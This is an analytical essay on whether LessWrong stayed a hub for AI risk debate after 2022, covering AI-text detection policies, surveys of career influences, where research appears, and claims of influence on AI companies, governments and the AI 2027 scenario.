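Among newcomers, 3 of 668 flags are wrong. Among approved users it is about one in six, though the detector is exactly the same. In general, if models write a share m of the posts, and the detector catches a share d of those and flags a share f of human posts, the share of flags that are wrong is

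f(1 − m) / (f(1 − m) + dm).

A lower threshold makes the difference larger. Suppose it raises the share of machine-written posts caught from 95% to 98%, and the share of human posts flagged from 1% to 3%. For every 1,000 posts by approved users, the detector then catches 1.5 more machine-written posts and wrongly flags 19 more human ones, so 37% of its flags are wrong. For newcomers, still only 1.3% of flags are wrong.

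This is an argument for setting a higher threshold for approved users or having a person check their flagged posts. Checking would not take long, since LessWrong accepted 507 posts in February 2026, and 57 flags per 1,000 would come to about one a day. Under the policy, rejection is automatic, and an author who thinks it is a mistake has to contact the team.

### Tests of Pangram

One moderator's comment suggests that LessWrong uses Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Independent tests have found it wrongly flags far fewer than 1% of human texts. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested it on 1,992 human passages in six genres and on matching passages by four models. It flagged none of the human blog posts and at most 0.75% of the human passages in any other genre. They chose a separate threshold for each genre to get the best results, which a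 site can't easily do, but Pangram also did very well at fixed thresholds.

In a test by the research group Epoch AI, the June 2026 version of Pangram flagged none of 495 human-written passages, which is still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%. Larger tests leave less uncertainty about this rate. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports one false flag among 5,000 scientific abstracts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that the newer Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages that the researchers believed to be free of AI text.

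If the detector in the invented example wrongly flagged only one in 5,000 human posts, it would make one such mistake among approved users for about every 250 machine-written posts it caught, instead of one for every five. If LessWrong gets similar results, extending the check to approved users was reasonable. But most of the human texts in these tests were written before ChatGPT. People who talk to chatbots every day may have started to write like them, and tests on older texts can't measure how often a detector would flag their writing.

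The share of machine-written text that Pangram misses varies much more. Jabarian and Imas found that it missed at most 2% for any combination of model and genre. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed none of the 297 texts that models wrote from a simple request. It missed 10% of the texts that imitated a particular author, and 25% of the scientific texts in that group.

Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models rewrite scientific abstracts, and Pangram missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of the rewritten abstracts, depending on the model. Abstracts are shorter and more formal than LessWrong posts, and the test didn't include Claude, which many LessWrong users write with. Pangram has since retired the version they tested. Even so, a detector that works well today may miss most of the text from a model released next month. If it missed 80% of newcomers' machine-written posts in the invented example, 560 per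 1,000 would reach the moderators.

Running several detectors at once isn't an easy remedy, because it flags more human text by mistake. Nakajima and Mizuno trained one detector for each of the 23 models and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. At least one detector flagged 11.9% of them. If the detectors' mistakes had been independent, the total would have been about 21% (1 − 0.99²³), so they shared some mistakes, but too few to keep the combined rate near 1%.

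Pangram may flag more posts because of permitted editing than through outright errors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged between 64% and 80% of human abstracts after a model had lightly edited them. LessWrong allows light editing. If 50 of every 1,000 posts by approved users were edited similarly, Pangram would flag at least 32 of them, compared with 47.5 posts correctly flagged in the invented example. The true number may be much lower, because a model that polishes a whole abstract can change more than the moderators would call light, and because LessWrong's threshold isn't public. Nanda's four posts scored 0.0 although models had helped substantially with them.

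The threshold also affects how the site treats mixed text. Pangram and its competitor GPTZero can label a text as AI, human or mixed. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that both rarely apply the AI label to human essays. If a mixed verdict also counts as AI, Pangram makes far more mistakes. GPTZero makes only slightly more, but about ten times as many if its less confident verdicts count too. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which an earlier version of Pangram had labelled as AI. The detectors disagreed on 118 articles, and in 108 of those cases only Pangram flagged AI. Nobody knew who had written the articles, so the comparison doesn't show which detector was right.

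Other organisations have also started to reject work based on a detector's results. According to Nakajima and Mizuno, the major AI conference NeurIPS used Pangram to screen one of its 2026 tracks and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review.

### Labels on the EA Forum

The EA Forum leaves machine-written posts up and tells readers about them. In *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (May 2026), Tremlett and Francis described this as a middle way between banning such text and leaving everything to votes. A ban would hurt writers who find models useful. If votes decided everything, readers would waste time on posts that look worthwhile but only pad out a couple of ideas.

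At first, authors had to disclose at the top of a post if a model had written part of it. Some readers disliked having to read past a disclaimer before every essay. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a forum user, thought the warning suggested that something was wrong with the post, and that authors might choose worse ways of working to avoid it. Tremlett replied that the policy was partly meant to slightly discourage AI drafting, and expected few posts to get worse as a result.

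The honour system failed in two ways. People who had used a model only for research, or not at all, added disclosures they didn't need. Others posted low-effort machine-written text under a note claiming that they had edited it substantially. The moderators had been checking posts with Pangram and found it "remarkably accurate". On 3 July 2026 they dropped the disclosure rule and began to label posts automatically.

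Depending on its score, a post now gets the label "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or no label. The moderators used broad bands so that they wouldn't have to rely on exact scores, and set the limits so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can see the label before they publish and can dispute it. Comments and short notes get no label.

A wrong flag does less harm on the EA Forum than on LessWrong, because the post stays up while the author disputes it. But readers still see posts that LessWrong would have rejected. One daily reader complained that 15 to 20 new posts appeared each day, most of them long and apparently machine-written. The labels didn't appear in the list of new posts, so they didn't help this reader decide which ones to skip. The reader wanted to give newcomers a chance, but found even the titles so tiring that he or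 she felt like leaving.

Another user, who worked more than 60 hours a week, said that complaints like this made them less willing to share ideas. They often had time to develop an idea with a chatbot but not to write it up alone. The head of the forum's team also defended some uses of models, citing a good post that two authors had made by talking through their detailed thoughts with a model. The team moves poor posts off the front page but decides each case separately.

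## Judging whether LessWrong remained a hub for AI risk debate

LessWrong can have clear rules and readable posts and still lose its place in the AI risk debate if researchers go elsewhere. People who call it a hub may mean any of four things, and it could have gained on some of them since 2022 while losing on others:

| Role | Sign of a gain | Sign of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers enter the field through it | More of the people starting work on AI safety credit the site | They come through fellowships, universities or the news |
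| Researchers publish there | A larger share of important research appears there first | Research appears in papers or on company blogs, and the site gets a link at most |
| Researchers argue there | Opponents answer each other at length and sometimes change their minds | They argue on X or in private, or stop reading |
| Outsiders get ideas from it | Officials, company leaders and journalists use ideas that began there | They use ideas with no connection to it |

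Rising activity on LessWrong wouldn't by itself show that the site remained a hub for AI risk debate. People now write so much more about AI than in 2022 that LessWrong could publish more research than ever and still matter less to the debate.

### Routes into the field

The best evidence about newcomers comes from two surveys by Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. It invited people it thought were doing promising work on reducing global catastrophic risks, from AI and other sources, and asked what had influenced them. About 200 people answered in 2020 and about 350 in 2023.

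In 2020, respondents first listed anything since their early teens that had helped them do more good than their peers, then chose the four most important items. Many of their choices, such as medical school or an altruistic temperament, had nothing to do with any organisation. They then rated 34 specific influences on a scale from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot", and could use each extreme no more than three times.

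Open Philanthropy turned each rating into a number v, for example −1 for a slight hindrance and 3 for help. It also gave each respondent a weight w, which was higher for people it expected to do more good. If S is the sum of w × v over everyone who rated an influence, that influence's share of the points was

S / (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ),

where the denominator adds up the sums for all n influences. No influence got more than 10%. The weights mattered a great deal for some of them. OpenAI did much better with weights than without, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer.

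Open Philanthropy also compared the points with spending. According to figures Lightcone Infrastructure published, LessWrong cost about $46 per weighted point, while the careers charity 80,000 Hours cost $88 and the Centre for Effective Altruism, together with the EA Forum, cost $223. A cheap site can do well on this measure even if its influence is modest.

The 2023 survey gives plain counts, which are more useful for judging whether LessWrong was a hub. Respondents picked their top four influences from a long list. About 125 chose 80,000 Hours, 90 chose university groups, 70 chose effective altruism conferences and 60 chose Open Philanthropy itself. Yudkowsky's writing got 45 votes and the rest of LessWrong got 40.

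LessWrong without Yudkowsky was a top-four influence for about 11% of respondents. Much of Yudkowsky's writing is also on the site, and between 13% and 24% of respondents chose him, LessWrong or both, depending on how many chose both. LessWrong was an important way into the field, but several others were more common.

Lightcone claimed much more in a funding appeal on the donation site Manifund, stating that "basically everyone" working on existential risk from AI had had their strategy majorly influenced by its work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The 11% figure falls well short of that, even allowing that a place in someone's top four is a stricter test than major influence and that some respondents didn't work on AI.

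Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy who had worked on several of its grants to Lightcone, considered the surveys good evidence that LessWrong had affected many careers, but thought they were bad at detecting harm. If LessWrong helped 10 people into the field and put 30 others off it, a survey of people in the field could reach the 10 but none of the 30, and the site would look purely helpful. The surveys did ask about harmful influences, but Rose doubted that the answers captured much. In 2020 the respondents also weren't anonymous to Open Philanthropy, which funded some of the organisations they were rating.

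A more basic problem is that the surveys barely cover the period after 2022. The first took place before the surge in AI posts, and the second covered influences from 2020 to early 2023. In the 2024 appeal, Habryka estimated that people usually take three to four years to go from first reading LessWrong to contributing actively, so someone who arrived because of ChatGPT would begin contributing in 2026 or 2027. Open Philanthropy acknowledged a related bias in its 2020 survey, which detected influences from some years better than others. No later survey of this kind seems to be public.

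Newcomers have gained other ways into AI safety. *Joseph Miller's Shortform* observed that machine learning researchers had often heard of the training programme MATS and wanted to join it even if they had very little interest in AI safety, because they saw it as a path to a prestigious job. A popular guide to AI fellowships consisted mostly of safety programmes. Someone who follows such a guide may join the field before reading LessWrong, or may never read it.

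This is one person's impression, and the fellowships can't measure precisely how many careers they changed either. In an audit of 17 AI safety training programmes, none had published a comparison group or followed up the applicants it rejected. Without such data, nobody can tell how many participants would have entered the field anyway. The same problem affects LessWrong, since a reader who credits the site with their career might have found the subject elsewhere a year later.

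### Where the research appears

A great deal of AI safety research never appears on LessWrong, though Habryka may be right that most of the good alignment research posted there appears nowhere else. By one count, large AI conferences had 9 safety papers in 2019 and 954 in 2026. Organisations and funders dedicated to AI safety had backed 5 of the 9 (56%) but only 150 of the 954 (16%). Most of the growth came from researchers outside the community that LessWrong developed alongside.

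The count relies on a language model to judge which papers are about safety, and it leaves out preprints and blog posts. Many of the papers may also be about problems that LessWrong's users care little about. But LessWrong's share has fallen unless its output of comparable research has grown about a hundredfold since 2019.

People who compile AI safety reading lists now have to look in many places. For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), reviewers went through every alignment paper on the preprint site arXiv, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year's worth of Twitter (now X). The review has about 800 links, up from about 300 the year before, though the reviewers also searched harder. They thought the Alignment Forum was still worth reading in full. They also listed active organisations that had published no technical safety work that they knew of, so some research isn't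 appearing on any public site.

In spring 2026 the founders of Alignment journal, a planned academic journal, wrote that no existing venue had a strong claim to be the field's "canonical destination". They thought online forums were extremely fast, but only the most popular posts could count on deep expert review. An author on LessWrong gets comments from whoever is interested. The founders plan to find suitable reviewers for the journal and pay them roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. One reviewer will also write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses.

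The journal's founders have a reason to stress the faults of existing venues. They also posted their plans on LessWrong, asked for feedback and editors there, and intend to advertise submissions on the Alignment Forum so that researchers can volunteer to review them. They evidently still expected to find alignment researchers on the two sites, even though they wanted the finished papers to appear elsewhere.

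Lightcone's best examples of influential research are mostly old. Its 2024 appeal lists 14 posts with testimonials from researchers and other users. Eleven date from before April 2022, three from later that year, and none from 2023 or 2024. This is weak evidence of a collapse in quality, because LessWrong's users review each year's posts about a year later and an influential idea can take years to spread. There had been little time for people to praise the posts from 2023.

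Old posts can also remain useful. David Bau, a prominent professor of AI interpretability, has introduced young students to the field with a LessWrong post on the "logit lens", a way to see what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its calculation.

In the 2025 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure admitted that the year had brought little new evidence about whether LessWrong causes intellectual progress. Habryka thought people had produced a lot of good work there, but didn't expect it to convince anyone the previous decade hadn't convinced. He also mentioned many discussions of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly at one narrow task starts to behave badly in general. He attributed these discussions to prominent research releases from the leading AI companies, so on this subject at least, LessWrong was partly a place to discuss research that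 had appeared elsewhere.

### Where people argue

In late 2024, Rose called LessWrong and the Alignment Forum "the main place on the public internet" for in-depth discussion of subjects such as AI safety research agendas. As a grantmaker in this field, Rose had to know where such discussions took place. Rose did not claim to owe the site anything personally and felt less at home in its culture than some other donors did, which makes bias in its favour less likely. Still, this was one person's judgement, and nobody seems to have counted the discussions.

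LessWrong could be the main place for AI risk debate without the arguments there being good. In the December 2023 feedback thread, one user "slightly" dreaded logging on and expected to find little insight, though they thought the groupthink had eased over the previous year or two. Another wrote that people had moved from trying to work out how things are to writing posts as moves in a battle, and that more and more of the top-ranking users were hard to convince of anything and didn't bother to engage with arguments. The same person still considered LessWrong far better than other public places online.

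A third writer had stopped posting strange ideas on LessWrong because commenters used to build on them but now didn't want to hear them. The writer also expected to reach many more people with YouTube videos, and didn't think LessWrong could do anything about that.

One user who had spent years in academia and used LessWrong for alignment work much preferred LessWrong and challenged anyone to name a better alternative. The thread can't show which experience was more common, because people who had already left were unlikely to see it and people with a complaint had more reason to write a long answer.

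Arnold has also described the site's debates about AI as "pretty tribal and bad on multiple sides". Arnold found the problem hard even to discuss, because any short description of it sorts people into groups and so reinforces the division. One user replied that everyone was tired of hearing every other group's opinions. In this user's account, Yudkowsky had been hearing the same weak objection since about 2005, while people worried about present harms and enthusiasts for faster progress were both tired of hearing about the apocalypse. The user thought people this tired tend to dismiss an argument once they recognise which group it comes from.

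Arnold basically agreed, having felt most tribal when other people seemed to be "willfully not getting it", and had noticed doing the same to them. Arnold thought the most promising remedy was to get a few prominent people on different sides to feel understood at the same time, so that they could all calm down.

Another user suggested that the site use agreement votes to group users who tend to think alike, then favour posts that are popular with several groups. For example, suppose 90% of one group and 10% of another like a divisive post, while 50% of each like a balanced one. Both posts average 50%, but multiplying the two shares would give the divisive post a score of 0.09 and the balanced one 0.25. Such a rule would reward people for persuading their opponents, but it could also favour bland posts that nobody minds.

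### X, blogs and company websites

Some arguments now start on X. In May 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticised Anthropic for relaxing a security requirement just before it announced that its protections met the standard. The requirement had covered employees who might try to steal a model, but the new version excluded those with access to the systems that run it. Greenblatt posted the criticism first as a thread on X and then as a short note on LessWrong (*Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*).

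When LessWrong users discussed whether to take part in the AI debate on X, one strongly advised against it. This user thought X trained people to seek quick approval and made their thinking short, vague and combative, which would be especially harmful for alignment researchers. Others suggested doing the thinking elsewhere and using X only to spread the results. If researchers follow that advice, LessWrong could remain the place where they work out their ideas even if they post a lot on X.

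Matt Brooks mapped the debate on X for *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*. Brooks started with about 50 hand-picked accounts, found other influential accounts among those they followed, and had a language model summarise the views of about 740 people from 400,000 of their posts. The model sorted these people into five camps. Two camps expect AI to be very dangerous, but only one of them wants an immediate moratorium. Of the other three, one wants to build general AI quickly, one wants open models for everyone, and one doubts that current methods will lead to general AI. LessWrong may be the best place to follow the argument between the two worried camps, but readers who want to hear all five probably have to look elsewhere.

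Neighbouring blogs have changed too. *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?*, apparently written in 2022, reported hardly any discussion of AI risk outside LessWrong and Scott Alexander's blog. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger with close ties to LessWrong, wrote few posts on it. When Brooks later ranked the websites that people link to when discussing AI, Mowshowitz's Substack was 13th.

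In the same ranking, Brooks found OpenAI's site first, Anthropic's third and the Alignment Forum fifth, ahead of Google DeepMind, the RAND Corporation and every university centre on the list. AI 2027, a scenario with its own website, was ninth. The top 30 also included four blogs by people closely associated with LessWrong.

The ranking exaggerates the importance of this circle, because Brooks took the links from LessWrong, the EA Forum, Substack and X, and chose the first X accounts by hand. LessWrong and arXiv aren't on the list, so it evidently leaves out some heavily used sites. Links to OpenAI may also point to product announcements rather than research. Even so, the list fits a field in which people read company websites and independent blogs alongside the Alignment Forum.

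A critic quoted in Lightcone's 2025 appeal thought LessWrong drew writers away from independent blogs and new Substacks, which would be more visible and influential. The critic also thought weighted votes and moderation encouraged groupthink, so even a large rise in activity on LessWrong could do harm. Rose similarly pointed out that important discussions on LessWrong count in its favour only if they wouldn't have been better on another platform. But writers can use both, as Mowshowitz does by publishing the same posts on his blog and on LessWrong. One person in the 2023 feedback thread had lately read only his posts and the less technical AI posts on LessWrong.

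### Influence on companies and governments

Lightcone's largest claims concern the people in charge. In both appeals, Habryka wrote that LessWrong's ideas had clearly and heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, which he listed as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI. A footnote in the 2025 appeal gives the evidence:

| Company | Habryka's evidence |
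|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Co-founder Shane Legg was an early LessWrong poster who credited Yudkowsky for his work on general AI. Demis Hassabis has often referred to LessWrong ideas |
| OpenAI | The ideas influenced its founders and early staff. Ilya Sutskever attended a rationality workshop in 2015 |
| xAI | Elon Musk has read LessWrong, and the book *Superintelligence*, which drew on its ideas, strongly influenced him |
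| Anthropic | Much of the leadership reads or writes on LessWrong |

He made these claims while asking for money, and he expected Lightcone to shut down without about $1.4 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155 raised. But the individual facts he cited are specific enough to check, and they are fairly strong evidence that LessWrong's ideas reached the people who founded these companies.

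These examples are weaker evidence about the years since 2022. Legg's posts, Sutskever's workshop and *Superintelligence* all date from before the team rebuilt the site. Only the statement about Anthropic clearly describes the present, and it includes no names or numbers.

LessWrong can also influence readers without leading them to the same conclusion. A reader who accepts that superintelligence is possible and enormously important may decide that nobody should build it, or that they should build it themselves before someone less careful does. One LessWrong user considered it a predictable failure of the community that its members kept starting companies to make AI more capable.

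The evidence about governments is more recent but less direct. Matt Clifford, who helped to prepare the UK's 2023 AI summit, found that the risks people in China wanted to discuss were "extremely similar" to those in a LessWrong or EA Forum post. He didn't know how much of this was cause and effect, and said that Chinese and Western experts had already been holding a lot of unofficial talks. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, answered a question about her "p(doom)", her probability of an AI catastrophe. Lightcone says the term comes from LessWrong comments. This shows that the site's vocabulary had reached discussions with a senior regulator, but Khan could have answered the question without having read LessWrong or changed any policy.

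In 2025, Habryka had the sense that ideas from LessWrong had also substantially influenced the debate on two California AI bills and the EU's AI Act. He gave no example of a provision that came from the site. Someone could test the claim by choosing a provision, such as a duty to be able to shut a model down, and tracing it through drafts and submissions to its earliest source. Finding that source in a LessWrong post would be much better evidence of influence than similar vocabulary.

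### AI 2027

The clearest case of LessWrong's circle reaching the public since 2022 took place on another website. AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes how companies could develop superintelligent AI within a few years and what might follow. The AI Futures team wrote it with Scott Alexander, and Lightcone built the site. Lightcone compared the two sites' traffic for 2025:

| | AI 2027 | LessWrong |
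|---|---|---|
| Users | 5 million | 4.2 million |
| Page views | 10 million | 22 million |
| Views per user | 2.0 | 5.2 |

AI 2027, a single scenario, reached slightly more people than all of LessWrong, and they spent about 745,000 hours on it, or roughly 45 million minutes. According to the previous appeal, LessWrong's readers had spent about 12 million minutes on the site in a year. If that grew in proportion to page views in 2025, it reached about 20 million minutes, less than half of AI 2027's total. The comparison is rough because the figures may not have been measured in exactly the same way.

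Many more people heard about the scenario without visiting. Two YouTube videos had about 9 million and 4 million views, and Habryka estimated that articles, videos and posts about it had reached around 100 million people. He also wrote that the US vice president had read the scenario.

LessWrong contributed to AI 2027 mainly through the people who made it. Since at least March 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures team had been writing on LessWrong about when powerful AI might arrive. That month he posted *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, about what people could build with a trillion times more computing power. Another LessWrong user wrote that the post's ideas were part of the best available way to forecast AI timelines. Alexander had been one of the original site's most popular authors. Both had years of practice defending their ideas to LessWrong's readers, and without it the scenario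 might have been worse or might not have existed.

Habryka gave Lightcone about 30% of the credit for the scenario's impact, mostly for the website's design. The AI Futures team's estimate was closer to 15%. Neither figure measures what the forum contributed, since a good web designer who had never heard of LessWrong could in principle have done the same job. Kokotajlo and Alexander had spent years arguing on LessWrong, and nobody could have bought that experience from a contractor.

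Lightcone also worked on the website and marketing for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a New York Times bestseller by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Habryka claimed only about 7% of the credit for this. Yudkowsky's TIME essay sent a wave of readers to LessWrong in 2023, but the scenario and the book had their own websites, where readers could find the whole case without visiting the forum.

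Habryka thinks the AI 2027 scenario's timelines are too short, calls its picture of the alignment problem "hilariously over-optimistic", and considers some of its forecasting models confused. A LessWrong reader would find such objections in the comments below a post, but someone who watches a video about the scenario may never see them.

### Whether the influence is good

One donor, who had learned to think about AI on LessWrong as a philosophy student, seriously considered that the site could be influential and still make things worse. The donor thought the outcome might depend on whether powerful people believe the warnings about AI in time, which might depend on who gives them. If leaders associate the idea with "nerdy weirdos" instead of respected professors such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, all the good LessWrong has done might not make up for it. The donor still gave Lightcone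 $10,000, partly because it seemed unusually honest.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) raised a related objection. It discussed a violent attack that people hostile to AI had celebrated and AI safety insiders had condemned. It suggested that the attack may have been foreseeable, because a technical community had sounded the alarm before building a broad political coalition that could give frightened people something useful to do. Careful demands, such as asking companies to pause if all the others do, attract only limited support.

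The objection assumes that the warnings reached people outside the site, so it supports the view that LessWrong's circle shaped what the public hears about AI. But the writer says people who don't spend time on LessWrong have very different instincts, so the site's ideas have spread much faster than its habits of argument.

### What the influx and the moderation changed

More interest in AI would have brought LessWrong more visitors and also given people more reasons to start newsletters, journals and fellowships. Rising traffic therefore doesn't prove that the moderators protected the site's position, and the growth of rivals doesn't prove that they drove people away. If attention to AI grows by a factor of a and LessWrong's readership by a factor of r, the site's share of that attention changes by a factor of

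r / a.

By a very rough estimate, LessWrong's share of online AI discussion fell to a little over a quarter of its earlier level (1.1 / 3.9 = 0.28), although its traffic was at a record. Its page views in 2025 were perhaps 10% above the previous peak, while AI stories in Hacker News's top ten grew almost fourfold between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, if the second half of that quarter was as busy as the first. Hacker News is only one forum, and its readers care more about new products than about AI risk, so the true fall could be much smaller.

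The donor with the philosophy background predicted a change of this kind because there were so many other places to talk about AI, not because of moderation. In the donor's view, LessWrong's contributions were still large but had become a much smaller share of the discussion. Habryka also doubts that the site's present influence will last through the coming decade. As more money comes to depend on AI, he expects the ideas that spread best to dominate the debate.

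The moderators' part in this is hard to isolate because they tended to tighten the rules when much else was changing. They set a stricter bar in April 2023, days after the TIME essay, and activity would have fallen after that wave ended regardless of what they did. Complaints about groupthink don't settle the question either, because some critics blame moderation for the groupthink, while others thought the site had too many newcomers who didn't understand its standards.

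Established authors who also have their own blogs would make a better test, because first-post review doesn't apply to them. If they began to post a smaller share of their AI essays on LessWrong after 2022, the likely reasons would be the crowd, the quality of the comments or a larger audience elsewhere. If the change came only after March 2026, the rule on machine-written text would be a more plausible cause, especially if only authors who write with models left. The posts and their dates are public, so anyone could count them.

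To study the effect on newcomers, someone could compare people whose first posts the moderators only just accepted with people whose first posts they only just rejected, and count how many in each group were doing useful work on AI risk three or four years later. If the two groups did equally well, the rejections probably did the field little harm, even if LessWrong lost some good writers. The rejected posts are public but don't show their authors' names, so only Lightcone could easily do this. The first large group, from spring 2023, joined long enough ago for this comparison.
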